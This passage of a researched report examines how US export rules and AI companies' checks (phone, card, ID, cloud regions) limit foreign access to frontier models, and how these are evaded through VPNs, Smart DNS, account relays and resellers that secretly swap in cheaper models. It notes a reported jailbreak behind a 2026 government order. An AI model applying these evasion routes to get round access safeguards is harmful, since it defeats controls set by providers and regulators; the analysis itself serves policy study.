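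This control would have required companies to get permission before sending a model's weights to data centres in many countries, because anyone who held the weights could run the model without the developer's involvement. A foreign customer who uses the model through an API receives no weights, so their access would not have counted as an export under this control.

The AI Diffusion Rule had little effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the classification for model weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

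#### Remote access as a condition of sale

BIS has restricted remote use of AI models in one narrower setting. In January 2026, BIS made it possible for approved buyers in China to receive some American AI chips, subject to conditions. Fenwick's *BIS Opens Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* describes a condition that the buyer, and anyone renting the chips from it, must not give prohibited users remote access to an algorithm trained on those chips. They also must not pass the trained weights to users they haven't disclosed to BIS.

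These conditions apply to the chip buyer's models, not Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but they show that BIS can write a rule on access to a model without mentioning where a connection comes from. The buyer has to know who its users are and what they are doing. A geofence would be of little use, because a prohibited military laboratory could be in the same city as the data centre.

The House of Representatives passed a broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It would let the Commerce Department control foreign persons' access over the internet to items that export law already covers, which would remove the main obstacle in BIS's old opinions. If enacted, the bill would not itself ban foreign use of AI models, and the department would still have to decide which items and users to restrict.

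### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Under the old view of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced chips could still rent those chips in a data centre in another country and use them over the internet. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) narrowed this gap in the chip controls in November 2026.

Under the rule, anyone exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. A data centre that already has chips can also need a licence if it later starts serving such customers.

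"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's calculations per second with the size of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres linked to work as one unit count together, so an operator can't stay below the limit just by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

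The rule depends on ownership, but place and purpose also matter. Chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from that requirement if the seller meets reporting rules. The data centre controls also exempt commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. Checking compliance will involve information about company records, contracts and computing use, which a geofence can't provide.

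#### Whether the rule reaches model APIs

The rule's summary is about chips, data centres and the sale of computing power, not about answering questions through an API. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the rule, likewise describes remote access to "chips and servers". ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI of any kind.)

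The rule could arguably be read more widely, because it covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and every answer from a model uses some. If an AI company ran its model in a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese-owned customer sent enough requests to occupy more than 760 H100s, someone could argue that the data centre was giving the customer significant computing power. BIS also lists both training and running advanced models as reasons for concern.

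The argument against applying the rule to API access is that renting computing power is different from buying a model's answers. Someone who rents chips can train their own model on them, while an API customer can only use the model on offer. The rule's stated aim of bringing remote access to computing power into line with controls on shipping chips fits rental much better. An ordinary API customer would also fall far below the threshold. A very large customer served from abroad is a harder case, and the outcome would depend on how BIS applied its definitions.

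The rule would cover even less if the model ran inside the United States, because it controls exports, reexports and transfers of chips, and a chip that stays in a Virginia data centre undergoes none of these. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could therefore face restrictions on renting 1,000 advanced chips in Malaysia, while an American company might still sell it access to a frontier model running in Virginia. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position on remote access but does not completely overturn it.

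#### When it takes effect

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the government published it in the *Federal Register*. BIS had announced it a few days earlier, which may explain why accounts differ slightly on its release date.

The rule's 90-day period applies only to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the affected companies before the rule was published. To continue, they must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise the rule. Morrison Foerster expects argument over the threshold and over BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements.

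### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest example of a limit based on nationality came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model from its more powerful Mythos class, which it had at first considered too dangerous to release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company also gave vetted partners a model called Claude Mythos 5.

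On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was switching off both models for every customer. Its other models remained available.

The government later eased the restrictions in part, and it withdrew the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

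According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that would let people use Fable 5 to find software flaws. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its faults. Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order, and a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

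That account comes from a company defending its product, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share. The government was apparently worried about how people would use the model, but if its concern was a jailbreak, restricting access by nationality was a crude way to address it. An American criminal could use the same method, and a German security engineer might use the model only to protect a hospital.

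#### Legal basis

It is not clear which law the government relied on. Anthropic called the letter an "export control directive" and said the government had cited "national security authorities", but did not name any law in its statement.

Under export law, BIS can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It did this with Nvidia in August 2022, restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China weeks before it published general rules. The June letter may have used the same power, though this is a guess.

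If so, the government would have had to explain what Anthropic was exporting. Under BIS's earlier opinions, people abroad who use software on an American server don't receive an export as long as they don't get the code or controlled technology. Inside the United States, a deemed export similarly involves releasing technology or source code to a foreigner, and a foreign Fable 5 customer in Boston received neither the model's weights nor its source code.

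The government had a stronger case for barring some of Anthropic's foreign employees, since an engineer working on the model might see its code or technical designs. For customers, it could have argued that a model able to find serious software flaws might release controlled technology in its answers, since US export law restricts some hacking tools and related know-how. But that argument covers only certain answers, and the order applied to all use of the models, including help with a school essay.

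As Anthropic described it, the June order covered every foreign country, which was also unusual, though not unheard of. Export rules often treat allies and rivals differently, so that a company needs permission to sell a product to China but not to Canada.

The government withdrew the order after 18 days, apparently before anyone had settled these questions. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

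#### Why everyone lost access

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government did not order Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans. The company cut off all customers, saying this was necessary "to ensure compliance", but did not explain why it couldn't separate Americans from everyone else.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic didn't know its customers' nationalities. Most online services have no reason to record them, and a name, an email address and a payment card don't establish citizenship. Anthropic said the order meant recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it acted on the day the letter arrived. Even a company with a good system for checking passports would struggle to check that many in one evening.

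Business customers would have made it harder to identify foreign users. Anthropic might know that a bank had bought access without knowing which of the bank's employees were foreign. The same could be true of Mythos 5's vetted partners, since approving an organisation doesn't reveal the nationality of everyone who works there. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the shutdown, such as uncertainty about the penalties for giving a foreigner access.

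A geofence that admitted only connections from the United States would have cut off most foreign users abroad. However, more than 20 million people in the United States, about 6% of the population, are not citizens. If they used Fable 5 as much as everyone else, they would have made about the same share of American connections. The order may have applied to fewer of them, if it followed the usual export rule and exempted permanent residents, but Anthropic didn't specify this in its summary. The geofence would also have blocked several million Americans who live abroad, while admitting any foreigner who connected through a VPN server in the United States.

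That might be good enough for a company trying to reduce foreign use, but it would not satisfy an order barring every foreign national, especially one that expressly included those inside the country. Perfect geolocation would not have helped, because the non-citizens in Boston and Houston were in the United States.

The shutdown is therefore poor evidence that geofences are easy to evade. Anthropic gave no sign of having tried one, and VPNs were not the main obstacle. The shutdown also doesn't rule out AI companies sorting users by nationality if they have time to prepare. They could require an identity check, such as a photo ID with a live selfie, before giving someone access to a particular model. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to assess users' nationality.

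Without such a system, Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, which was the only response that users couldn't get around with a relay. This blocked all the foreigners covered by the order, but it also cut off Americans, who were not covered.

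## How AI companies check who is using a model

Anthropic and OpenAI check more than location when someone opens an account. They may also ask for a phone number, a payment card, a photo ID or company records, depending on who the customer is and what they want to use. Each of these establishes something that tends to go with location, such as which country's phone company serves the customer, but none shows where the customer is now, and most of the checks happen only once.

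### Address, phone and card

AI companies first check the user's network address. OpenAI's help centre has an article for people who can't sign up because of an "unsupported country". OpenAI also lists the countries where it offers its API, and warns that using or offering access to the API elsewhere may get an account blocked or suspended. The company can recheck the address on every request without troubling the customer, which it can't do with a phone code or a passport.

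New Claude users must enter a six-digit code that Anthropic texts them. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, the number must come from a supported location, and nobody can skip the step. The company refuses landlines and internet-based numbers such as Google Voice, and it lets one number verify at most three accounts. OpenAI's *Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice, or other VoIP* similarly restricts users to mobile numbers, because fraud and abuse are more common with other kinds. Google only sometimes asks for confirmation by phone when people create or sign in to a Google account, and says it does so to prevent spam.

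A correct code proves that someone can receive texts sent to that number, which is a rough guide to where they are. Anthropic's phone check rejects a Chinese student who has just landed in Boston with a Chinese SIM card, although the company's terms allow her to use Claude there. It also accepts the usual phone of an American visiting Shanghai, where the terms bar him from using Claude.

Still, a phone number is harder to change than a network address. A VPN supplies a new address in seconds, while a new number has to come from a phone company in a permitted country. Because each number can be used for only three Claude accounts, anyone who wanted 1,000 accounts would need at least 334 numbers.

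*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) lists a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address among Anthropic's basic requirements. A card number identifies the bank that issued it, and so usually a country. The company can also compare the billing address the customer typed with the one the bank has on record. Together, the card number and address show where a customer banks, which for most people is where they live. Anthropic has a free plan, so this check presumably affects only people who want to pay.

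WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026) reports that people in China can generally use ChatGPT and other Western AI tools with a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international payment method. If the companies checked only network addresses, the VPN would be enough. Many people in barred countries already have a foreign number and card for ordinary reasons, such as having studied abroad, and others acquire them to use the tools.

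### The identity check of April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to check identities this thoroughly.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes ID checks as being for "a few use cases", which is narrower than TechRadar's report that Claude's users would soon need ID to use the service. Anthropic may ask for ID when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images users submit. It accepts physical passports, driving licences and national identity cards, but not scans or digital IDs. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government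 ID* says that a change to Anthropic's privacy policy formalised the arrangement on 8 July.

Matching a live face to an ID document is good evidence of who a person is, but weaker evidence of whether Anthropic's terms allow them to use Claude. The company accepts ID from most countries, and a Chinese passport doesn't show whether its holder lives in Shanghai or Boston. A passport would have been much more useful for enforcing the US government's June 2026 order, which depended on nationality. For Anthropic's own regional limits, the main benefit may be that the company learns the user's name, which makes it harder for them to return after a ban.

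OpenAI's check is more closely tied to location because *API Organization Verification* requires a document from a country or territory the company supports. OpenAI accepts residence permits and work authorisation cards, so a Chinese citizen living in the United States could probably use an American document. Neither company's check prevents a person from verifying an account and then letting someone else use it.

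#### The effect on founders in China

Soon after Anthropic announced its new check, The Information reported that the check threatened Chinese start-ups that had been quietly relying on Claude. It gave the example of the co-founder of a Beijing company that makes AI applications, who lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the week after the announcement. He didn't know whether the policy was the reason. By the end of the weekend he was using Codex, OpenAI's rival tool.

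OpenAI also bars customers in China, but according to The Information it didn't require ID. That seems true of what the founder needed, but not of everything OpenAI sells. A year earlier, Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* described an ID check for organisations that wanted to use OpenAI's most advanced models through its API. One ID document could then verify one organisation every 90 days. By October 2026 OpenAI had tightened the limit to one account or organisation per person.

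If Anthropic's policy caused the founder's switch, the policy succeeded. The switch did much less to keep frontier models out of China, because he replaced one frontier model with another in a few days.

Other people in China noticed no change. Qian mentions in her acknowledgements that she could still use Claude in mainland China, through a VPN server in Singapore, without triggering the ID check. In June, two months after the check began, people in China posted their impressions of Fable 5 on social media in the few days before Anthropic switched it off. But WIRED found frequent complaints from users whom Anthropic had suspended without warning, even though they had a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign card.

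These anecdotes don't show how many people the check stopped, but they are consistent with a selective system, in which users face the hardest check only after something prompts Anthropic to require it. If so, the system's strength depends on how well Anthropic chooses which accounts to check.

### Company records and API keys

A business has to show that it exists and identify the person acting for it. Anthropic asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and for photo ID from the person completing the form. OpenAI may also ask for a tax number, official documents and proof that the person has authority to act for the business. It may compare the answers with government registers and screen the business for legal and other risks.

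This can establish where a company is registered, but Anthropic's ownership rule also requires it to know who controls the company. Neither help page lists shareholders among the details a business must supply. Staff could use the registration number to look them up, but a register may list only the immediate owner. If a Chinese company owns a Singapore start-up through a Cayman Islands holding company, for example, the register may list only the holding company.

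OpenAI customers who fail verification keep their accounts and can still use whatever they already had access to. The check therefore protects particular models and features but gives little protection to the rest.

Once a business has an account, its software sends an API key, a secret string of characters, with each request. The AI company uses the key to identify which account to charge. The key works from any computer and contains no information about the person whose question the software is passing on.

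Microsoft sells access to Claude through its cloud service. It accepts API keys for ordinary Claude models, but it requires its corporate log-in system, Entra ID, for Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most restricted models. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that anyone who gets hold of a key can use it, while an administrator can tie a log-in to a particular employee or program.

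### Review after admission

The checks described so far happen only once, so they can miss later changes in a person's circumstances. Someone may open a Claude account while studying in Canada, with a Canadian phone and card, and then go home to a barred country. The company can detect the move only from the network address or a later review of the account.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to ask business customers for information to verify their identity and how they use the service. It can also suspend customers if it "reasonably believes" that they or any of their users are breaking its rules, including the list of supported countries. A spokesperson, Michael Aciman, told WIRED that Anthropic uses a range of evolving detection systems against unauthorised access, including identity verification.

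Reviewers judge who is probably using an account. Suppose an account with a British phone number and card sends requests through a data centre in Singapore every weekday, during Singapore office hours. The user might be in Shanghai, which is in the same time zone, but could equally be a British engineer who has moved to Singapore and uses a company VPN. A reviewer would need more than the IP address and the hours of use to tell which.

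### Access through a cloud company

Many businesses get Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure rather than from Anthropic's website. These services rent out computing power and add the model to the same bill. The cloud company does much of the work of approving the customer.

Anthropic still decides which countries are eligible when cloud platforms offer Claude. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic, not Amazon, as the seller of Claude, under terms that apply Anthropic's country list to customers and their users. Anthropic (2024) included the same restriction in its terms for Google Cloud. On Azure, Microsoft refuses to set up a Claude model if the customer's billing account is in an unsupported country.

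Cloud companies vary in how closely they check customers. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, customers need a valid payment method and must submit a form giving their company's name, website, industry and intended use of Claude. A developer without a company can link to a personal portfolio instead. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, so presumably nobody reads it first, and one way of connecting to Claude on Bedrock doesn't require the form. The form is unlikely to keep many people out, though it may be useful later if a customer turns out to be using Claude for something other than the stated purpose.

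Microsoft had tighter rules in June 2026. It limited Claude to customers with certain kinds of business agreement and excluded student accounts, free trials and accounts that ran entirely on promotional credits. Customers also needed Anthropic's approval to use Mythos Preview.

#### What a cloud "region" means

Cloud companies divide their data centres into regions. A region in this sense is where the computing happens, which isn't necessarily where the user is. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists up to three options for each model: AWS can process a request in one chosen region, anywhere within a wider area such as the European Union, or anywhere in the world. Customers often choose according to where the law requires their data to stay.

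A customer can be in a different country from the cloud region it uses. In mid-2026, Microsoft required Claude projects to be in one of two regions, in the eastern United States or Sweden. A manufacturer in Japan could therefore legitimately use Claude through the Swedish region, and that choice would not show where its staff were.

A customer who selects an American cloud region can still be refused a model because of their country. In *Bedrock Claude Model Access Request Failure*, a 2024 thread on AWS's user forum, a customer had selected a region in the United States and gained access to models from other companies. AWS refused the request for Claude with a message that the offer was not available "in this country". The accepted reply guessed that the account was registered in China. The message shows that AWS was checking something other than the selected region.

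#### What Anthropic can see

Reviewing an account is harder when another company runs the service. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* says that offering Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds does not give Anthropic access to a customer's set-up there, including the content. However, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, notes in its *Change record* (2026) that since June 2026 Amazon can share request metadata (information about a request, not the text of the conversation) with Anthropic for certain products, such as Claude Code.

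On Azure, by contrast, Anthropic runs the models and processes the data itself, using Microsoft's hardware, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. That should give Anthropic a better view of how customers use the models.

### Users the AI company never meets

Anthropic's commercial terms allow a business to build Claude into products for its own customers. If a travel company in Spain puts a Claude-based assistant on its website and someone in Moscow asks it to plan a holiday, the question goes to the company's server, which sends it to Anthropic with the company's API key. Anthropic receives a request from a verified Spanish business at a Spanish address. It has not asked the person in Moscow for a phone number and may have no way of knowing about them.

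The terms make the travel company responsible for this. Its users must also be in supported countries, and Anthropic can suspend the company if they aren't. The company has to decide how to keep out users in other countries. It might use a simple geofence, require users to have an account with it, or overlook the requirement entirely. The user in Moscow faces only the travel company's checks, which could be much weaker than Anthropic's.

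The terms forbid customers to resell Claude itself without permission. This rules out account relays, which are servers that send other people's requests through the operator's own accounts. But offering an assistant that answers almost any question is close to reselling access, and the AI company may need to look at the product to tell the difference.

A large employer can pass on access in a similar way. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts. Staff used them through an internal network connected to Ant's Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's summary of the report, *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, instead reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they reached through VPNs.

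Those two arrangements call for different remedies. ByteDance's engineers were individuals hiding their location, so better VPN detection might catch them. Ant's staff got access through a real company in a permitted country. To catch them, Anthropic would have had to find out who owned the company and who was behind the connection. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies could also get access through cloud providers, and that Anthropic was moving to close these routes.

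### Smart DNS tried on an AI service

A hypothetical woman wants to use Claude from a country where access is barred. She has a Smart DNS subscription, a local phone and a local bank card, and she has never had a Claude account.

1. **The look-up.** Her Smart DNS seller reroutes only the sites on its list, which are mostly television services. If Claude isn't among them, she connects from her own address and the geofence refuses her. Suppose the seller has added it.
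2. **The network address.** Anthropic receives a connection from the seller's proxy in the United States. She passes, unless the company recognises the proxy or compares the addresses of several connections, as a streaming service could.
3. **The phone number.** Anthropic asks for a number from a supported location. Hers is from a barred country, and Smart DNS can't change that. She stops here, without an account.

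Her card is also local, so it would have been a second obstacle if she had tried to buy a paid plan. She can't use the API directly either, because she needs an account to get a key.

The result changes if she opened her account during a year in Canada. Anthropic checked her phone number then, so her network address may be the only thing it checks when she logs in from home. Smart DNS could be enough to get her in until a review or an ID request blocks her. It could also get her into the Spanish travel assistant, if that site relies on a geofence and her Smart DNS seller relays the site's traffic.

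#### The filter on the user's side

In China, Smart DNS may fail before the connection reaches the AI company, because the national filter, often called the Great Firewall, inspects outgoing traffic and Smart DNS leaves the site's name readable.

The domain name first appears in the DNS look-up. In *Measuring the Accessibility of Domain Name Encryption*, Hoang, Polychronakis and Gill tested about 1,500 domains that earlier projects had reported as censored in various countries. Between November 2020 and May 2021, they found false DNS answers in China for 305 domains using local resolvers and for 300 using public ones such as Google's. Changing resolver, as a Smart DNS customer does, made almost no difference because the filter sits on the network route and sends a forged answer, which usually arrives before the real one.

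If the look-up gets through, the name appears again in the browser's opening message to the proxy. Hoang and colleagues also found that China blocked connections that used an early method of encrypting the name. A VPN avoids both problems by encrypting the look-up and the opening message, although the filter may block the VPN itself.

These measurements are more than five years old, and they apply to an AI service only if its name is on the filter's list. But a user in China who needs to get past both the government's filter and the AI company's geofence has good reason to choose a VPN.

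### Streaming and AI services compared

Streaming services and AI companies often use location checks for different purposes. Netflix accepts customers in Portugal and uses their network address to decide which films to show them, so it has no reason to reject a Portuguese phone number or bank card. Anthropic doesn't want customers in China at all, so a Chinese number or card can be grounds for refusal.

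| | Streaming block | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider checks | Mainly the network address | Network address, phone number and payment; sometimes photo ID or company records |
| When it checks | When the viewer visits or starts a film | At sign-up, on each request, and when something prompts a review |
| What it can see | The subscriber's account, addresses and viewing history | For direct customers, their account details and requests; for users of another company's product, often only that company's server and key |
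| What it can revoke | The stream or the account | An API key, an account or a whole organisation's access, but not answers already given |
| What a leak costs | A viewer in the wrong country, mostly at the expense of whoever holds the rights there | Anything from help with homework to help with a cyberattack, or material for training a rival model |

The harm a leak could do gives AI companies more reason to be strict, but that harm varies enormously between users. Most people who get round the limits probably want help with programming or writing, and stopping them does little for anyone's security. A company that demanded a passport from every customer would put off many honest ones to catch a small number who could do serious harm. Checking only some customers is therefore reasonable, provided that the company chooses well whom to check.

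The third step in the argument against regional limits, that limits on AI access rest on the same check as a streaming block, holds for some ways of reaching a model but not others. It is wrong for someone opening a new account directly with Anthropic, because a cheap network relay alone normally won't get them past the phone check. It is closer to the truth for people who already have an account, because the company may check only their network address from day to day. It can be entirely true of a product that another business has built on the model, if that business uses only a geofence.

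## Resold access to AI models through shared accounts

Someone who can't pass Anthropic's phone check can still use Claude by paying a person who already has an account. Sellers provide this access through account relays, which people in China call "transfer stations". The operator gives each customer a key, and the customer's software sends its requests to the relay, which passes them on through the operator's accounts. Customers typically pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and Qian points out that they need neither a VPN nor a foreign bank card.

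The trade is not well hidden. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access to American models.

### How an account relay differs from Smart DNS

Smart DNS and account relays both put a server in a permitted country between the user and the service. A Smart DNS proxy forwards encrypted traffic that it can't read, and the user still needs their own account. With an account relay, the operator is the AI company's customer. The relay has separate encrypted connections to the user and the AI company and decrypts everything that passes between them, so the operator can read, store or change every request and answer.

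| | Smart DNS | Account relay |
|---|---|---|
| Account the AI company sees | The user's | One the operator opened or bought |
| Phone number, card and ID behind it | The user's | Those of whoever opened the account |
| Network address the AI company sees | The proxy's, and sometimes the user's own | The relay's |
| What the operator can read | The names of the sites the user visits | Every request and answer |
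| Who loses access if the AI company closes the account | The user | Possibly nobody, if the operator has other accounts |

Suppose a relay in Los Angeles has 50 accounts and 1,000 customers in China. The AI company sees 50 customers in California, each using the model as much as 20 ordinary people. Its geolocation database correctly places the relay in Los Angeles, so even a geofence with perfect data would admit it. The image test that catches Smart DNS doesn't help either, because the customers' devices never contact the AI company, leaving no second address to find.

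The operator can also spread one customer's requests across many accounts. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks involving AI, warns that such services mix traffic from different accounts and cloud platforms, which makes misuse hard to detect.

### Legitimate aggregators

Many companies resell access to AI models openly. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes services that let a developer use models from several AI companies with one key and one bill. *KeyPooling* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter, one of the best known of these services, handled about 2% of all the text that language models processed in May 2026.

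Like an account relay, an aggregator can take a request, send it through its own account and return the answer, but it does so with the AI company's permission. Qian says legitimate aggregators have agreements with the AI companies and charge standard rates.

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues defined a "shadow API" by three features they could check from the outside: the service offers models in regions where the AI company doesn't, sells access through its own credentials and doesn't publish where it sends requests. They found 17 such services. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid business registration in China.

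A service that meets the definition of a legitimate aggregator can still let barred users in. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) lists transfer stations and aggregators that automatically obscure information about their users as two routes that Chinese AI companies have used. An aggregator that checks its customers carelessly can defeat a regional limit unintentionally.

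### How many relays there are

In the largest measurement, researchers at the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the number later passed 80,000, as Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. An AI company therefore can't stop most relays by blocking one or two hosts. Blocking hosting companies in general would cut off genuine business customers, whose software also runs in data centres.

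All but 58 of these relays ran one of two open-source programs by the same developer. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 services they studied also used open-source systems, but mainly a different pair, which hardly appears in Team Cymru's results. This suggests that the count is low because it misses relays running other software.

In other respects the count may be too high. Cimpanu (2026) notes in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that companies use similar software internally to save money by storing the answers to repeated questions. A programmer can also set up a relay for personal use. Cimpanu says that Team Cymru examined a sample of 100 servers and found them relaying traffic, mostly from China, to large Western AI services. That is good evidence about those 100, but it doesn't establish that all 80,000 were doing the same, though Markovic's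 headline implies they were.

#### Users and traffic

Team Cymru looked more closely at one cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them over eight days in late August, sending about 14 terabytes of data and receiving more than 7.

This works out at about 13 addresses per relay. Nobody knows whether this cluster is typical, so multiplying 13 by 80,000 doesn't reliably show that a million people in China use relays. Counting addresses is also different from counting people, since an office of 200 programmers may share one address and a single phone may use several in a week.

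Team Cymru also found 17 relays that sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, perhaps for distillation, but it couldn't confirm this because it couldn't read the requests or answers.

Ordinary programming could produce the same ratio. Language models generally keep no memory between requests, so the user's software has to resend the whole conversation every time. For example, an AI coding agent working with 300 kilobytes of code and earlier messages would send all of it at each step and might get back 5 kilobytes of new code and instructions, a ratio of 60 to 1.

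With those invented but plausible figures, 81 gigabytes is 270,000 requests, or about 16,000 for each relay. A few dozen busy programmers per relay could send that many in about a week. Distillation might even produce a lower ratio, since a company that asks short questions and collects long, reasoned answers would download more than it uploads. But a company copying the model's skill at long programming tasks would produce traffic much like the programmers'.

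Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, which Qian mentions as another hint of relayed use. Some of that use is probably Chinese traffic passing through Singapore by VPN or account relay. But Singapore also has many technology companies and regional head offices, and no published method separates their use from the relayed traffic.

### Where the low prices come from

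AI companies charge API customers by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Qian investigated relays for the newsletter ChinaTalk, partly through informal conversations, and found that they commonly charged one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Some charged 10% of the official price or less.

Few resellers handle every step themselves. Some specialists supply accounts, including ones that have already passed phone or identity checks, and others handle foreign payments. The relay operator spreads customers' requests over the accounts and replaces any that the AI company closes. Some customers are themselves resellers, who buy in bulk and sell to individuals on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Qian argues that this division of labor makes the market resilient, because if one relay is closed, its suppliers and customers can find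 another.

Team Cymru's research supports that description. The most common relay program listed 26 commercial sponsors on its public page. Fifteen sold access to models through relays, seven sold connections through household internet lines, and two sold accounts for AI services.

Part of the discount comes from the AI companies' own pricing. Anthropic's top subscription costs a flat $200 a month and can provide far more use than $200 would buy through the API, so an operator can divide one subscription among several customers. Operators also collect free trial credit and use discounts meant for schools and businesses.

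Other resold access is stolen. Qian reports that some accounts cost operators almost nothing because they were bought with stolen cards, but found it hard to verify their share of the total. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a related trade in stolen log-ins for AI services, which has left victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands.

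The most worrying explanation is that operators profit mainly from customers' data. A relay can keep a full copy of every conversation, and long programming sessions in which a person has corrected the model's mistakes are valuable for training other models. Several Chinese developers told Qian that operators offered cheap access only to attract customers whose records they wanted. Qian treats this as unverified. Collections of Claude's answers circulate publicly with no clear source, but nobody has shown that relay operators systematically sell such records, or to whom.

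### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

A relay operator can also save money by sending requests to a cheaper model and labelling the answers as Claude's. If someone in Shanghai pays for Claude and gets answers from a small Chinese model, the relay has defrauded the customer but hasn't given them access to a frontier model.

Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, identified 17 relays and tested three in depth, though Qian describes the study as an audit of 17. The researchers gave the same questions to the official APIs and the three relays, using eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

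The study's most quoted result involves Gemini-2.5-flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models at the time. It answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the relays. On legal reasoning, it scored at least 40 percentage points lower through each relay than through Google's API.

The three relays may not all have swapped the model. The researchers also ran a fingerprint test, which identifies a model by comparing its answers to chosen questions with those of known models. It identified the model at every relay as Gemini-2.5-flash. The three relays also gave answers consistent with Google's at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. They may have shared a supplier, or used settings that weakened the model. Zhang and colleagues say that the scores alone can't establish the cause.

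The evidence of swapping is stronger for other models. The researchers ran the fingerprint test on 24 combinations of relay and model, and 11 failed. At two relays, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. The test was right 96% of the time on servers the researchers had set up themselves, so test errors are unlikely to explain most of the 11 failures.

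Customers could easily miss a swap. One relay's version of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, appeared to be the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two models directly, they scored almost the same on difficult science questions, at 44.61% and 42.93%. The only clear gap was on competition mathematics, where the OpenAI model scored 14.44% and the Chinese one 3.33%.

Other audits found problems at a minority of services, or only with some models. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 combinations of service and model on six platforms and found that seven, mostly involving expensive models, were inconsistent with the official version. Lin and colleagues audited ten commercial aggregators and also found undisclosed switching, as well as bills that didn't match the advertised prices. Paying a more established reseller evidently doesn't remove the problem.

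#### Tests of newer models

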